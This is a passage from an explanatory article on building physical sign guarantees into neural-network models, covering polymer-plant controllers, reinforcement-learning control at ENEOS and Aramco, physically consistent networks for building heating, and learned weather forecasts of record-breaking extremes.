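and it must lie between *a*ₖ − Σⱼ|*c*ⱼ*v*ⱼₖ| and *a*ₖ + Σⱼ|*c*ⱼ*v*ⱼₖ|. The training software can calculate both limits from the weights alone, without trying a single input. To guarantee a positive gain, it only has to keep the lower limit above zero. These limits may be wider than the range the slope really covers, so the software will also reject some networks that would have been harmless.

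An ordinary tanh network can guarantee the sign of the gain more simply. Each unit contributes *c*ⱼ*v*ⱼₖ(1 − tanh²(*z*ⱼ)) to the slope, and the part in brackets is never negative. If training keeps every product *c*ⱼ*v*ⱼₖ positive, the output always rises with the input. A network whose output always rises, or always falls, is called monotonic. AspenTech's patent, *Computer Method and Apparatus for Constraining a Non-Linear Approximator* (Turner, Guiver and colleagues, 2004), also describes pairing the signs this way. This prevents gain inversion, but the slope can still come as close to zero as the data allow. Some later monotonic networks use a more general version of the straight-line trick. If a network's slope stays between −1 and 1, adding 1.1*x* to its output keeps the total slope between 0.1 and 2.1.

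On data from a polypropylene plant, the bounded derivative network explained 93% of the variation in melt flow index, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows. Its form guaranteed that more hydrogen would always raise the predicted index. Turner and Guiver give no figure for an ordinary network on the same data, so the result doesn't show how much the guarantee reduced accuracy. The two AspenTech documents also disagree about what the network can fit. The 2003 paper calls it a universal approximator, a model that can fit any smooth curve if it has enough units, but the patent says it isn't one. The patent is right about the constrained version, since a model that must always rise can't fit a curve that rises and then falls. However, engineers can leave some inputs unconstrained.

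### What the guarantee leaves out

The slope limits are a hard constraint on the model, even for combinations of inputs that nobody has recorded, but they do not guarantee that the plant behaves the same way. An engineer who had run the fermentation tank only with scarce sugar might require a positive gain everywhere, which would force the model to get the sign wrong once excess sugar began to slow growth. In *Introducing the bounded derivative network* (2005), Turner and Guiver accept that extrapolation is usually no advantage unless engineers fully understand the process.

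The model's gain can also have the right sign but be far too small. If the model's slope is 0.1 where the plant's is 2.1, a controller that divides by the model's gain will make every movement 21 times too large. It will overshoot the target by 20 times the original error, then miss by even more in the other direction. The slope limits would not prevent this, though limits on the valves would eventually stop it.

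Turner and Guiver claim that their network is always invertible, meaning that the controller can always work back from a desired output to the settings that produce it. This follows from the positive slope when there is one input and one output, but limits on the individual gains are not enough when there are several. The gains of 1, 1, 1 and 1.01 in the two-valve example all lie between 0.1 and 2.1, but they lead to movements of about 100. Engineers would also need a condition on how the gains combine.

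Even so, the guarantee addresses a real danger. Turner, Devine and Versteeg (2003), in *An Essential Evolution in Nonliner Polymer Production Control*, describe grade changes as the most dangerous procedures on a polymer plant apart from start-up and shutdown. They considered it too expensive to prove an ordinary network safe after training, though researchers have since proved some properties of small networks, including ones for aircraft. Accurate models of heated buildings have also shown gain inversion.

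### Limits around an ordinary network

Pavilion's controller, which Piche and colleagues describe, already used a network in a more restricted way than the ten reasons imply. Its engineers trained the network on years of plant records, but only to predict where the outputs would settle for given inputs. A simple linear model, with a few constants from plant tests or existing knowledge, described how the outputs moved to those values. When operators asked for a new grade, the software calculated the gain at the starting point and at the destination, and interpolated linearly between the two.

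Users could set limits on both gains. Any value on a straight line between two permitted gains is also permitted, so with a lower limit above zero the controller never plans its route using a gain of the wrong sign. This puts a hard constraint on the gain, though not on the network itself. The network also helps determine the destination, and limiting the gain doesn't correct errors in the destination. Piche and colleagues add that the limits helped win over engineers who were used to linear models, because they could introduce the curvature gradually.

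In *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints*, Hartman (2000) trained the network itself to respect limits on the gain for each input-output pair. Piche and colleagues had added this method to their software. Turner and Guiver object that it checks the gains at only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. If so, the constraint is soft, because the gain may reverse between the points checked. For a reactor with seven inputs, testing ten values of each would require ten million combinations.

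Pavilion's main example was a Chevron polyethylene reactor in Cedar Bayou, Texas, with seven inputs and five outputs. The reactor made about 230,000 tons a year and changed grade every few days. By Pavilion's account, the controller halved both the variance of the melt index and the average time to change grade, and ended unscheduled shutdowns. The controller had been running for two years. Pavilion counted over 50 applications of its model in several industries.

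AspenTech counted over 30 applications of its network, all in polymer production. Its main example was a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, where SABIC, the operator, reported faster grade changes, higher output and less substandard material, without giving numbers. AspenTech showed only simulated grade changes for this plant. Neither AspenTech's paper nor Pavilion's compares the two products on the same reactor. Pavilion's results show that engineers could run a reactor well with a neural network if they restricted what it did, which is hard to reconcile with the advice never to use one.

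### Copying a trusted model

A later controller at the chemical company Dow used the bounded derivative network differently. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014) describes a line of seven reactors where temperature's effect on polymer quality varies by a factor of up to 20. The laboratory measures quality only once or twice a day, and a temperature change can take two to seven days to show up in the results. The plant sometimes runs at about a third of its normal rate or with one reactor out of service.

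Dow already had a validated model of the chemical reactions, which engineers had used offline to choose temperatures. AspenTech's controller could not use that model directly, so Dow's engineers ran the model for about 50,000 cases, trained a bounded derivative network on the results and then tuned the network against plant data. The simulated cases included conditions that the plant records might not have covered. The engineers also knew from the chemistry what sign each gain should have, and they checked the network's slopes against the original model's across the operating range.

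The controller went into service in October 2012 and was still in continuous use when Dow reported on it two years later. It held quality better across different production rates than the offline temperatures had. The guarantee agreed with knowledge that Dow had tested independently, which is when a guarantee is most useful. But Dow had to build and validate the chemical model first, and AspenTech's programmers had to remove limits in their software to handle the amount of computation.

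### Learning the valve movements directly

Some newer plant controllers do not divide by a gain. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns which actions score well. The trained controller sets valve positions directly from measurements. It can still move a valve the wrong way if its training was misleading, so its users rely mostly on testing and on protection outside the learned part.

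The Japanese automation company Yokogawa tested such a controller with the chemical maker JSR, whose synthetic-rubber business is now ENEOS Materials. The plant in Yokkaichi has a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Two valves had to keep the liquid in the column level while using as much waste heat as possible, and changes in the weather kept disrupting this balance. Conventional controllers had failed at this, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

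The company and its customer introduced the controller in stages. The program first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design information (Yokogawa, 2022). Engineers then compared its decisions with past and live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For the next six months, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, operators reviewed the program's suggestions and manually entered the ones they accepted. The program controlled the valves itself only after this period, and within fixed rules. The plant kept its alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and operators could switch the program off at any time.

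It ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022 without an operator taking over, and made no substandard product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the program, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later came to trust it, and some now learn from its unusual moves.

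ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in 2023, after about a year of operation in which outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. The comparison is with manual control because no conventional controller could do the job. Yokogawa also called the controller robust because the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's later account, a new, more stable version started work after the shutdown in spring 2022, so a revised model produced at least some of the year's results. By 2026 the controller had run for over four years, and ENEOS reported no problems with the model.

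These safeguards resemble the ones that Turner and Guiver mocked, and ENEOS treats them as a matter of principle. Its production technology manager, Yoshiro Sakura, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the AI was never the only safety barrier, and advised against replacing conventional controllers where they already work well. The fixed rules and interlocks limit what the program can do, but they don't determine which way it moves a valve within those limits. The plant depends on the quality of the simulator, the six months of review and the operators' ability to step in to guard against movements in the wrong direction. This is reasonable for a column that people had been adjusting every 15 minutes, but would be less so where a wrong movement did damage before anyone could react.

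Yokogawa has since used the method on a larger scale. In October 2025 it announced that several coordinated programs were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Again, the programs were first trained on a simulator and ran with the plant's existing safety functions in place. In the first results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

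In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) explains that the learned controller runs as a block inside the ordinary plant controller, where operators can follow it like any other control loop. Customers no longer need a separate integration project to install one, but they still have to evaluate the trained model themselves before they switch it on, and decide whether to repeat anything like ENEOS's six months of review.

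## Building heating: accurate models that ignored the heater

A thermostat responds only to the current temperature. Model predictive control, which polymer plants use, could also plan ahead, for example by warming rooms while electricity is cheap. But it needs a model of how the rooms respond, and every building is different, so most buildings still run on simple rules. A neural network could learn each building's model from its own records. Researchers at the Swiss institutions Empa and EPFL trained one that predicted room temperatures three days ahead more accurately than a standard physical model, but its predictions were almost the same whether the heating was on or off.

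### Rooms as electrical circuits

The usual grey-box model of a room treats heat like electric current. Temperature corresponds to voltage, walls are resistances that slow the flow of heat, and the air, furniture and concrete are capacitances that store it. Engineers call this a resistance-capacitance or RC model. For a room with a single store of heat,

*C* d*T*/d*t* = (*T*ₒᵤₜ − *T*)/*R*₁ + (*T*ₙₑₓₜ − *T*)/*R*₂ + *Q*ₕₑₐₜ + *Q*ₛᵤₙ

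where *C* is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the resistances of the outside wall and the wall to the next room. This is an energy balance, much like the sugar balance in a fermentation tank. Engineers fix its form and fit *C*, *R*₁ and *R*₂ to records. *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods* (2021) starts from a balance of this kind but drops the heat that occupants give off, partly because nobody could forecast when people would be at home.

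Building controllers use RC models mainly because they are usually linear, so with a suitable objective a computer can reliably find the best heating plan. RC models also need little data, and an engineer can check whether a fitted resistance is plausible for a real wall. Detailed simulators such as EnergyPlus describe much more of the physics, but they are hard to calibrate and require design data that owners often lack. Sunlight is a weak point of RC models because the heat that comes through a window depends on the sun's angle, the direction the window faces and any shade, and somebody has to work this out for each room.

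### A flat in Dübendorf

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, compared ten models of a real flat in Dübendorf, Switzerland. The flat has two bedrooms with a living room between them, and ceiling panels that carry hot water in the heating season and cold water in the cooling season. The researchers had three years of records. Each model received the actual weather and heating or cooling power, and predicted the temperatures of the three rooms at 15-minute intervals over three days. The table gives the mean errors of five models across more than 750 of these three-day periods.

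| Model | Guaranteed signs | Mean error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear RC model | Yes | 1.79 |
| RC model with a learned correction | Yes | 1.50 |
| Recurrent network | No | 1.27 |
| Recurrent network with a penalty for wrong signs | No | 1.37 |
| Physically consistent network, best version | Yes | 1.17 |

The recurrent network is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common black-box model that processes a series one step at a time and carries information forward. Judged by error alone, it was clearly better than the RC model.

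The researchers then changed only the heating in one bedroom. They gave the models a heating pattern recorded in March 2021, the same pattern turned into cooling, and no power at all. The LSTM's three predictions were almost indistinguishable, and at times it predicted a lower temperature with heating than with cooling. A physically consistent network predicted that heating would warm that bedroom first, then the living room, then the other bedroom.

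A controller using the LSTM to save energy while keeping the rooms comfortable would probably turn the heating off, since the model predicts that this makes no difference.

### Why the records hide the heater

Di Natale and colleagues suspect two causes. Windows cover the flat's whole east side, so the weather strongly affects its temperature. And although several controllers ran the heating over the three years, all were meant to keep the flat comfortable, so they reacted to the weather in similar ways. The weather data therefore indicates what the heating was probably doing, and a network gains little accuracy by also using the heating data.

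A simplified example shows how badly this can mislead a model. Suppose the indoor temperature settles at *T* = *T*ₒᵤₜ + *gu*, where *u* is the heating power and *g* is its gain, and a perfect thermostat always supplies just enough heat to keep the room at 21 °C. Then *T*ₒᵤₜ + *gu* equals 21 in every record, and all three of these formulas fit the data exactly:

*T* = *T*ₒᵤₜ + *gu*

*T* = 21

*T* = 42 − *T*ₒᵤₜ − *gu*

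The first is correct. The second ignores the heater. In the third, more heat lowers the temperature, which is the gain inversion that worried polymer engineers. More records from the same thermostat would not help choose between them. Real thermostats are less exact, so real records contain some evidence about the heater, but often not much. *Robust Parameter Identification of a Reduced-Order Building Thermal Model* (Sippl, 2026) describes this as a general problem with building data, because indoor temperatures vary little and the influences on them tend to change together.

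The hospital records in the pneumonia study had the same flaw. Extra care for asthmatics hid their risk, just as extra heating on cold days hid the effect of the cold. Test data from the same source cannot reveal the problem, but anyone who suspects it can run the model twice with different heating and compare the results.

The linear RC model also missed most of the heating effect, although it got the direction right. The network's flexibility was therefore only part of the problem. The records also contained too little information about the heater, and a simple physical model could not make up for that.

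### How two modules fix the sign

The group had introduced its physically consistent network a year earlier, for a single bedroom of the same flat. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, require that more heating, a warmer day outside or a warmer room next door must raise the predicted temperature at every later step. If *k* is the current step and 0 ≤ *j* < *i*, the conditions are

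∂*T*ₖ₊ᵢ/∂*u*ₖ₊ⱼ > 0

∂*T*ₖ₊ᵢ/∂*T*ₒᵤₜ,ₖ₊ⱼ > 0

∂*T*ₖ₊ᵢ/∂*T*ₙₑₓₜ,ₖ₊ⱼ > 0

Cooling counts as negative *u*, so the first condition also means that more cooling lowers the temperature.

The network meets these conditions by splitting the temperature into two parts, *T* = *D* + *E*. A black-box module computes *D*, and a small RC model computes *E*:

*D*ₖ₊₁ = *D*ₖ + *f*(*x*ₖ)

*E*ₖ₊₁ = *E*ₖ + *au*ₖ − *b*(*T*ₖ − *T*ₒᵤₜ,ₖ) − *c*(*T*ₖ − *T*ₙₑₓₜ,ₖ)

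*D* starts at the measured temperature and *E* at zero. The function *f* is an LSTM whose inputs *x* are sunlight, the time of day, the day of the week and the month. The constant *a* has one value for heating and another for cooling. This is a parallel hybrid, but training fits both modules together. Adding the two equations gives

*T*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *b* − *c*)*T*ₖ + *au*ₖ + *bT*ₒᵤₜ,ₖ + *cT*ₙₑₓₜ,ₖ + *f*(*x*ₖ)

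One unit of heating raises the next temperature by *a*. At each later step a fraction 1 − *b* − *c* of that rise remains, so after *j* steps the effect is

(1 − *b* − *c*)ʲ⁻¹*a*

This is positive whenever *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and *b* + *c* is less than 1. The black-box module does not appear in the result, so it can be arbitrarily complex.

The researchers started training from rough values for the flat. They assumed that full heating warms a room by 1 °C in two hours, or 0.125 °C per step. They also assumed that a room loses 1.5 °C in six hours when it is 25 °C colder outside, which makes *b* about 0.0025, and they chose *c* in the same way. With these values, 15 minutes of full heating raises the temperature by 0.125 °C, and about 0.08 °C of that remains a day later.

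The guarantee depends on withholding the heating power and the outdoor and neighbouring temperatures from *f*. If *f* received the heating power, it could learn the term −2*au* and reverse the heater's effect. In the later study, *a*, *b* and *c* stay positive during training because each is a positive starting value multiplied by an exponential. Training doesn't force *b* + *c* below 1, but the sum stayed far below 1 in practice. Anyone can check that sum directly, so verifying this property of a large neural network requires inspecting only a few constants.

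The guarantee does not cover sunlight, so the model could still predict that more sun cools a room. It also does not cover the size of the heating effect, so the physically consistent network may predict the right direction of a temperature change but the wrong number of degrees. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* varied with the random start of training, and unrealistic starting values could produce a much worse model. When the researchers compared different heating plans for the same days, they could check predictions only for the plan the flat had followed, because they had no measured temperatures for the others.

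The extra structure did not make the model less accurate. Averaged over several random starts, the best version had an error of 1.18 °C, against 1.33 °C for the LSTM. In the single-bedroom study, the LSTMs fitted the training data much more closely than the physically consistent networks but did worse on new data, which may explain the difference. These errors are probably too low for all the networks, because the researchers also used the test periods to decide when each network was at its best.

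The structure did have other drawbacks. The best version needs a separate network for each room, which takes more computing. In the single-bedroom study, a plain RC model was more accurate one hour ahead, with an error of 0.19 °C against 0.31 °C, but far less accurate three days ahead, at 1.48 °C against 0.88 °C.

### A penalty that left the signs wrong

Another way to encourage correct signs is to leave the network's form unchanged and penalise wrong signs during training. Di Natale and colleagues tried this with the LSTM by adding a heavily weighted penalty whenever extra heating or warmer weather lowered the final predicted temperature. The penalty was proportional to the size of the wrong slope.

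The researchers then examined over two million slopes in the trained network. The penalty had made the slopes smaller but had not changed the share with the wrong sign. A network can lower this kind of penalty without correcting the sign. Shrinking a slope from −0.5 to −0.005 removes 99% of the penalty, but the network still predicts that heating cools the room. Fitting the data did little to correct the signs either, because the network could predict the temperature well without the heater. With the penalty, the network's mean error also rose from 1.27 to 1.37 °C.

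The researchers did not tune the penalty's weight, and they penalised only the last temperature of each prediction to save computation, so a more thorough version might work better. It would still be a soft constraint, so users would have to check the signs after every training run. The two-module network, which imposes a hard constraint, had no wrong signs among the effects it covers.

### When the timetable changes

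A shortcut learned from a thermostat's routine should fail when the routine changes. A study from Padua, *A comparison between grey-box models and neural networks* (2023), tested this on simulated houses by comparing an LSTM with RC models that had one, two or three stores of heat. The RC models trained on three to seven days of data and the LSTM on 14 to 34.

The LSTM was slightly more accurate on average while the thermostat followed its usual timetable. The researchers then added a two-hour period around midday when the winter target was 19 °C instead of 20 °C. For heavy brick and concrete houses in winter, the LSTM's root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, rose from 0.34 to 1.34 °C. The error of the RC model with three stores rose only from 0.38 to 0.48 °C. The researchers did not check the sign of the heating effect, but a failure this large after such a small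 change suggests that the LSTM had learned the timetable. On measurements from a real laboratory building, with no timetable change, the two models' errors were about equal, at 0.51 and 0.50 °C.

Zhan, Botterud and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with Corner Cases in Occupant-Centric Control*, ran a similar test in six real university classrooms. In the first winter, the heating followed a fixed daily schedule. In the second, it followed the class timetable, so each room had a different pattern on each weekday. The researchers trained four models on the first winter and tested them on both.

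| Model | First winter (°C) | Second winter (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.89 | 1.21 |
| LSTM with a penalty for wrong signs | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Physically consistent network | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| RC model | 1.39 | 1.78 |

The three networks were almost equally accurate in the first winter's test. In the second, the two LSTMs sometimes treated the radiator as if it cooled the room. In one room, they predicted that the temperature would rise after the radiator switched off at 9 pm. In another, they predicted warming when radiators came on in two other classrooms, an error that disappeared when the researchers set those radiators to off in the models' inputs. The penalty slightly reduced the average error, but Zhan and colleagues concluded that the penalised network handled its inputs in essentially the same way as the plain one.

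Their physically consistent network differed from the Swiss one in being a single network with no negative weights, and its designers removed connections that would have let heating affect earlier temperatures. This second design also kept its accuracy, which makes it more likely that the fixed signs were responsible. But fixed physics did not always help. The RC model got worse too, probably because it was too simple to follow irregular days in crowded, sunny rooms. The Padua RC models had an easier task because the simulation supplied the exact amount of heat that people and appliances gave off.

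One day more than 90 people came into a classroom that normally held fewer than 50, and the room overheated. In three-hour forecasts made before the crowd arrived, only the physically consistent network predicted a rise in temperature. The other three models predicted a fall, which would have led a controller to start cooling too late.

### The benchmark that favoured black boxes

A larger comparison, *Physics vs. Structure* (Vasisht, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested five kinds of model, including physically consistent networks, on a detailed simulation of a commercial building with several zones, and varied the training data and how the models linked the zones. In most test cases, black-box models that treated each zone separately were more accurate than physics-constrained models that linked the zones. They also generalized better outside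 the training conditions, where physical structure should have helped most.

The team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, had no obvious reason to want this result, because three of its members had earlier promoted the opposite approach. In *Physics-constrained Deep Learning of Multi-zone Building Thermal Dynamics*, Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2020) built physical limits into a network for a real 20-zone office and reported that it worked well.

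| Study | Building | Change in the test | Usually more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Natale and colleagues | Real flat, three rooms | None | Physically consistent network |
| *A comparison between grey-box models and neural networks* | Simulated houses | Thermostat timetable | RC models |
| Zhan and colleagues | Six real classrooms | Heating schedule | Physically consistent network |
| Vasisht and colleagues | Simulated commercial building | Several, including unfamiliar conditions | Separate black-box models |

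Part of the disagreement may come from how the models link the rooms. Unlike the losing models in the benchmark, the winning ones had no physical constraints and treated each zone separately. In a linked model, an error in one room's temperature spreads to its neighbours. In the Swiss results, too, the best physically consistent network was the one trained separately for each room. Its error was 1.17 °C, compared with 1.22 and 1.25 °C for the two versions that trained all the rooms together. So the benchmark may be stronger evidence against linking rooms than against fixing signs.

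The training data may also matter. In a simulator, researchers can heat a building in ways that no occupant would accept, such as at full power on a warm afternoon. With enough such data, a black-box model can learn what the heater does, and guaranteeing the sign of the heater's effect adds little. The data from the Swiss flat came only from controllers that kept people comfortable. Owners of real buildings could get more varied data by deliberately changing the heating for a few nights, which is much easier to justify than sending pneumonia patients home at random.

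How well a black-box model handles unfamiliar conditions depends on what has changed. It may cope well with unusually cold weather if the thermostat still reacts as usual, yet fail when a new controller changes the link between weather and heating. Installing a predictive controller changes that link. Vasisht and colleagues limit their conclusion to the type of building they studied, and a linear heating module may also suit an air-heated commercial building less well than a flat with ceiling panels.

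### Predicting well and controlling well

All four comparisons score models on predicted temperatures, but a building's owner cares about comfort and energy bills. *Beyond Model Accuracy* (de Laat, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, also measured comfort and energy use. It compared a model with an RC structure, in which heating could never cool a room, with a standard black-box linear model. The black-box model predicted temperatures slightly better, with an error of 0.39 °C against 0.43 °C, but gave one radiator implausible effects on the rooms. In a seven-day simulation, the controller with the RC model used 25% less heating energy than the one with the black-box model, and the rooms strayed less from comfortable temperatures. The simulated building was itself linear, and the controller had exact measurements and perfect forecasts, so the difference might be much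 smaller in a real building.

In *Performance evaluation of physical consistency approach for optimizing residential space heating system* (2025), Ran, Wang and colleagues used a physically consistent network to train a controller for a home during a cold snap. They report energy costs nearly 48% below those measured in the home. But that figure compares the new controller with the old way of running the heating, so it does not show how much of the saving came from the model's structure.

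A model with large prediction errors can still be useful for control. The RC model in the classroom study had the highest average error in both winters, yet engineers had already used it successfully to control the same rooms.

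## Weather forecasting: better on most days, worse on record-breaking ones

A building's heating model may fail when somebody changes the thermostat's timetable. Weather models face a similar problem because a warming climate keeps producing temperatures above any in their training data. Weather forecasting is also one of the clearest successes of black-box modelling. In the past few years, neural networks with no built-in physics have often beaten the best physics-based forecasts on average accuracy. A study from April 2026 found that physics-based forecasts were still better for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, but later tests have greatly narrowed that conclusion.

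### Two ways to make a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes this estimate by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in small time steps. Clouds are too small for the grid, so scientists approximate their effects with formulas they tune by hand. ECMWF's high-resolution model, HRES, has grid cells about 9 kilometres wide and 137 vertical levels. In Ljung's terms, it is off-white because it consists of physical equations with some fitted constants.

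A learned model usually starts from the same kind of estimate. A neural network predicts the whole atmosphere several hours ahead, often six, and feeds each prediction back in as input until the forecast covers ten days or more. It is typically trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining historical observations with an older version of its physics-based model. The network is a black box because no physics is built into its structure, but it depends on physics-based software for both its training data and its starting estimate.

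Learned models are much faster and simpler than physics-based ones. They can produce a new forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, according to Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, has 5,417 lines of code, compared with 376,578 in a physics-based model from the US weather agency NOAA, according to Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*.

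### The test on broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, a model from Shanghai. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, which supplied nearly all of the training data. Any later value beyond these counted as a record, so an unusually mild January day could be a heat record.

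In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at midnight or noon Greenwich time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands. But only about one in 1,100 of the cases tested was a heat record, so average scores are almost no guide to how well models forecast them.

Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). Pangu-Weather did not, but all three learned models predicted wind better than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The researchers found the same pattern for 2018 and in tests of versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's live data.

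The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A model whose forecasts stopped near the old record would show the same pattern, with a forecast about 5 °C too low when the temperature beat the record by 5 °C. HRES's underestimates of heat and wind also grew slightly with the margin, but its error for cold records stayed nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks have a soft upper limit near the most extreme values in their training data, while physical equations have no such limit.

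Learned models can sometimes predict unprecedented weather, however. GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because its global training data included similar storms elsewhere. A record temperature in one grid cell is likewise often ordinary in a hotter one, but given their failures on heat, the networks evidently did not transfer everything they had learned from hotter cells.

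The models in the study date from 2022 and 2023. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, described them to Carbon Brief as an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

### Misses and false alarms

Scoring models only on record-breaking days can favour one that predicts too many records, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a city's record is 38 °C, and tomorrow's high has a four-in-five chance of being 36 °C and a one-in-five chance of being 41 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 37 °C, so it will be 4 °C too low whenever the day breaks the record. A model that always forecast 41 °C would score perfectly on those days despite being 5 °C too high on all the others.

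To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome. When both HRES and the live version of GraphCast predicted a record, HRES again had smaller errors. But this check leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised on its own. They also compared how many records each model caught at different false-alarm rates, and HRES again did better.

Zhang then studied the problem more closely with a second team. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with live versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer learned model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022. The figures below are the paper's rates converted into counts for every 100 heat records that occurred, averaged over lead times from one to ten days.

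| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. On these figures, HRES is the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. This may well be true of heatwave warnings, although people may start ignoring them if two in three are wrong.

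The ranking therefore depends on how the score weighs misses against false alarms. HRES ranks higher if the score ignores false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and the learned models did much better on it at longer lead times. They conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in how readily they predict them.

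The networks' tendency to forecast averages cannot by itself explain why HRES did better on records. In the example above, a physics-based model might forecast 36 °C four times in five and 41 °C once, with no ability to identify which days will be hot. On the days that reach 41 °C, its mean squared error would be 20, compared with 16 for the network that always forecasts 37 °C. To beat the network on those days, it must either predict heat too often or be better at identifying which days will be hot. HRES clearly predicted heat too often. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so it may have been better at identifying when those would occur, at least for the first day or so.

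An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), tried to remove the difference in forecasting habits. It took HRES and the three learned models from the April study (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) and replaced each forecast for 2020 with the range of weather that tended to follow similar forecasts from that model. After this adjustment, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including for records. However, the study fitted the adjustment to the same year it used for scoring, and its grid was six times coarser than Zhang's, which smooths out local peaks. The result is therefore better evidence of the learned models' potential than of how well their raw forecasts currently perform.

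### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Forecasters have long dealt with uncertainty by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting states, which produces an ensemble of possible forecasts. The share of these that break a record gives the probability of a record. Newer learned models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN, also produce ensembles, so they no longer have to forecast a single average. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data.

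Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of the heat records set over land in 2022, and the learned models did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, the error in record probabilities was 24% lower for FGN and 21% lower for GenCast than for the physics-based ensemble. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than all 50 physics-based members had predicted 36 hours earlier, while GenCast gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

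A simple statistical adjustment corrected some of the physics-based ensemble's weakness. Wessel and colleagues fitted the adjustment to the ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, which made the ensemble a basic parallel hybrid. The adjusted ensemble missed only 9–16% of the records in 2022, about as few as FGN. But it now predicted records too often, and the learned models still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

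The results also depend on which estimate of the actual weather the researchers use. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's live analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models in this test had received extra training on the live analysis. When scored against ERA5, they lost most of their advantage, and at some times of day the physics-based ensemble predicted records better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, where the learned models' errors in forecasting records were 7–19% lower than the physics-based ensemble's. The April study has the same problem, because it scored the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis.

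This is good evidence that the best learned models are no longer worse than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat. It covers only one year and one variable, though, and doesn't include record wind or rain. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may still have trouble extrapolating in general.

### Where a hurricane goes and how strong it gets

Hurricane forecasters score predictions of a storm's track, or path, separately from predictions of its intensity, or wind strength. Google DeepMind's hurricane model has led in track forecasting for two seasons. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports preliminary figures for the 2026 season up to 6 September, compiled by a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model had smaller track errors than any other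 publicly available model. Five days ahead, its errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts, which human forecasters prepare. It also beat the official forecasts at most lead times in 2025.

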